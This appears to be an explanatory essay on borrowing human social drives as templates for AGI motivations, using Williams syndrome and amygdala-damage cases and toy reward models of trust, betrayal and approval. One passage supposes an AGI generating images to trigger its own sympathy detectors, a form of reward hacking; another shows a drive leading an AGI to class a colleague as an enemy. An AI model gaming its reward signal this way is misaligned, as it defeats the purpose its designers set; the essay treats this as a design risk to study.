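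Everyday examples are good for finding ideas, but they are also limited as evidence because they are too easy to explain in several ways. Byrnes once thought people want approval from those they like or admire. He now thinks they want it from anyone whose reactions feel important, such as a boss they like only mildly. His example is his nine-year-old son, who longed to impress his parents but hardly cared about a four-year-old who idolised him. This fits the new theory, but it would also fit the old one if the boy admired his parents more than the four-year-old.

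Culture may supply much of what looks inborn. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people learn even mental-state inference largely from their culture. When a commenter raised Heyes's view, Byrnes replied that no culture makes people kind by preventing them from ever thinking of cruelty, so people need some motive for choosing kindness over it. This is a good argument that culture depends on existing motives, but a designer cannot learn from it how much of the adult motive was present at birth.

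Caroline Zitzer-Comfort and colleagues (2007) asked parents in the United States and Japan to rate the sociability of children with and without Williams syndrome. In both countries, children with the syndrome scored higher than those without it, but Japanese children with the syndrome scored about the same as typical American children. Part of the difference between countries may reflect how parents in each use a rating scale. If the difference is real, the same genetic change produces different levels of friendliness in different cultures, and a designer would have no single right level to copy.

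### The same drive in a different kind of agent

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* warns that human instincts have only ever operated in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed. An AGI with the same drives could therefore behave differently. For example, an agent might have a friend-or-enemy setting, f, of 0.9 for a colleague, update it with a learning rate of 0.2, and treat each of the colleague's mistakes as a betrayal.

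In ordinary office life, the colleague makes one mistake for every nine friendly encounters. A mistake lowers f to 0.52, and the next nine encounters bring it back to about 0.94. If an AGI instead reads an error log containing only the mistakes, its f falls to 0.52, then 0.22, then −0.03, so after three entries it classes the colleague as an enemy. The drive and its settings are the same in both cases, but a person would rarely experience a colleague as an uninterrupted list of errors.

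An AGI might also fail in ways that no human does. Byrnes notes that inborn detectors respond to some inputs they did not evolve to detect, and he imagines a strange image that triggers one but that a person would see only once in a hundred lifetimes. An AGI that could generate millions of images and observe its own reward might find a pattern that triggers its detectors as a delighted friend would. It could then satisfy its sympathy by looking at the pattern. Clinical cases would not reveal this problem, because people cannot search for such images so quickly or read their own reward signals.

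Byrnes still prefers to start from a human template because a completely new kind of motive would have no history of failures for designers to check.

### Three faults behind the same misplaced trust

Even when a template is relevant, the same behaviour can have several causes. Suppose a colleague introduces an agent to a contractor, who cheats the agent twice and then asks to borrow its key card. If the agent agrees, it gains 1 point from enjoying his company. With f = 0.5 and a = 2 for everyone involved, his pleasure adds w_A to the agent's reward if it agrees, and his annoyance subtracts w_A if it refuses. An ordinary agent has a w_A of 1. Its wariness is 4 with strangers, but starts at 0 with someone a colleague introduces and rises to 4 if that person cheats it. For simplicity, the example leaves out sympathy and any later losses.

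The ordinary agent would get 1 − 4 + 1 = −2 for agreeing and −1 for refusing, so it refuses. Three different faults would make it agree:

- **No wariness:** the wariness term is always 0, so agreeing is worth 1 − 0 + 1 = 2.
- **No learning from betrayal:** wariness of strangers is normal, but wariness of the contractor stays at 0 after he cheats, so agreeing is also worth 2.
- **Strong desire for approval:** wariness rises to 4 as it should, but w_A is 3, so agreeing is worth 1 − 4 + 3 = 0 and refusing is worth −3.

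All three agents show the same misplaced trust in this encounter, but two more situations would distinguish them. In one, a complete stranger asks for the card. In the other, the contractor applies through an office that will never tell him who decided, so the agent can't gain or lose his approval.

| Agent | Contractor asks in person | Stranger asks in person | Contractor applies through the office |
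|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| No wariness | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| No learning from betrayal | Agrees | Refuses | Agrees |
| Strong desire for approval | Agrees | Agrees | Refuses |

The human cases can fit more than one row. People at the Williams syndrome summer camp might belong with the agent that has no wariness, but their worry about seeming rude also resembles a strong desire for approval. The Iowa patients, whose whole amygdala was damaged, judged untrustworthy faces too favourably, as an agent without wariness might. The South African patients, who had basolateral damage, did not adjust to a selfish partner, which is closer to a failure to learn from betrayal. "Amygdala damage" therefore does not correspond to a single fault that a designer could look for.

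The table is also incomplete. An agent that mistook both thefts for accidents would give the same answers as one that could not learn from betrayal. To distinguish them, a developer would have to show the agent clear proof that the contractor meant to steal and then see whether it still lent him the card.

### What one case can establish

One well-documented case can show that a combination of traits is possible. EVR, for example, showed that knowing what to do does not guarantee doing it. This conclusion does not depend on which brain region was responsible, whether the brain has separate modules, or how many other people are like him, so most of the objections above would not undermine it, provided the observations of EVR were accurate.

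The case also suggests testing whether an agent does what it says it should do for a friend. If it doesn't, the developer has found a fault, whether or not the agent works internally like EVR. Similarly, Feinstein's experiment is a reason to test an agent's reactions to several kinds of danger, even though an AGI would have no lungs and might have nothing like panic.

Developers cannot use clinical cases to estimate how likely a fault is. Urbach-Wiethe disease is rare for genetic reasons, which are unrelated to how often a training run would produce an agent that ignores betrayal. The lack of any known patient with a particular combination of traits also doesn't show that the combination is unlikely in an AGI, because a person with it might not survive childhood or might never have a reason to see a doctor.

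Jonas and Kording advise trying methods first on systems whose workings are known. Developers could check the reliability of these inferences in this way by building simple agents with known reward functions, secretly changing one setting in each, and asking researchers to identify that setting from behaviour alone. If experienced neuropsychologists often named the wrong setting in an agent with only ten settings, developers would have good reason to distrust similar diagnoses of an AGI.
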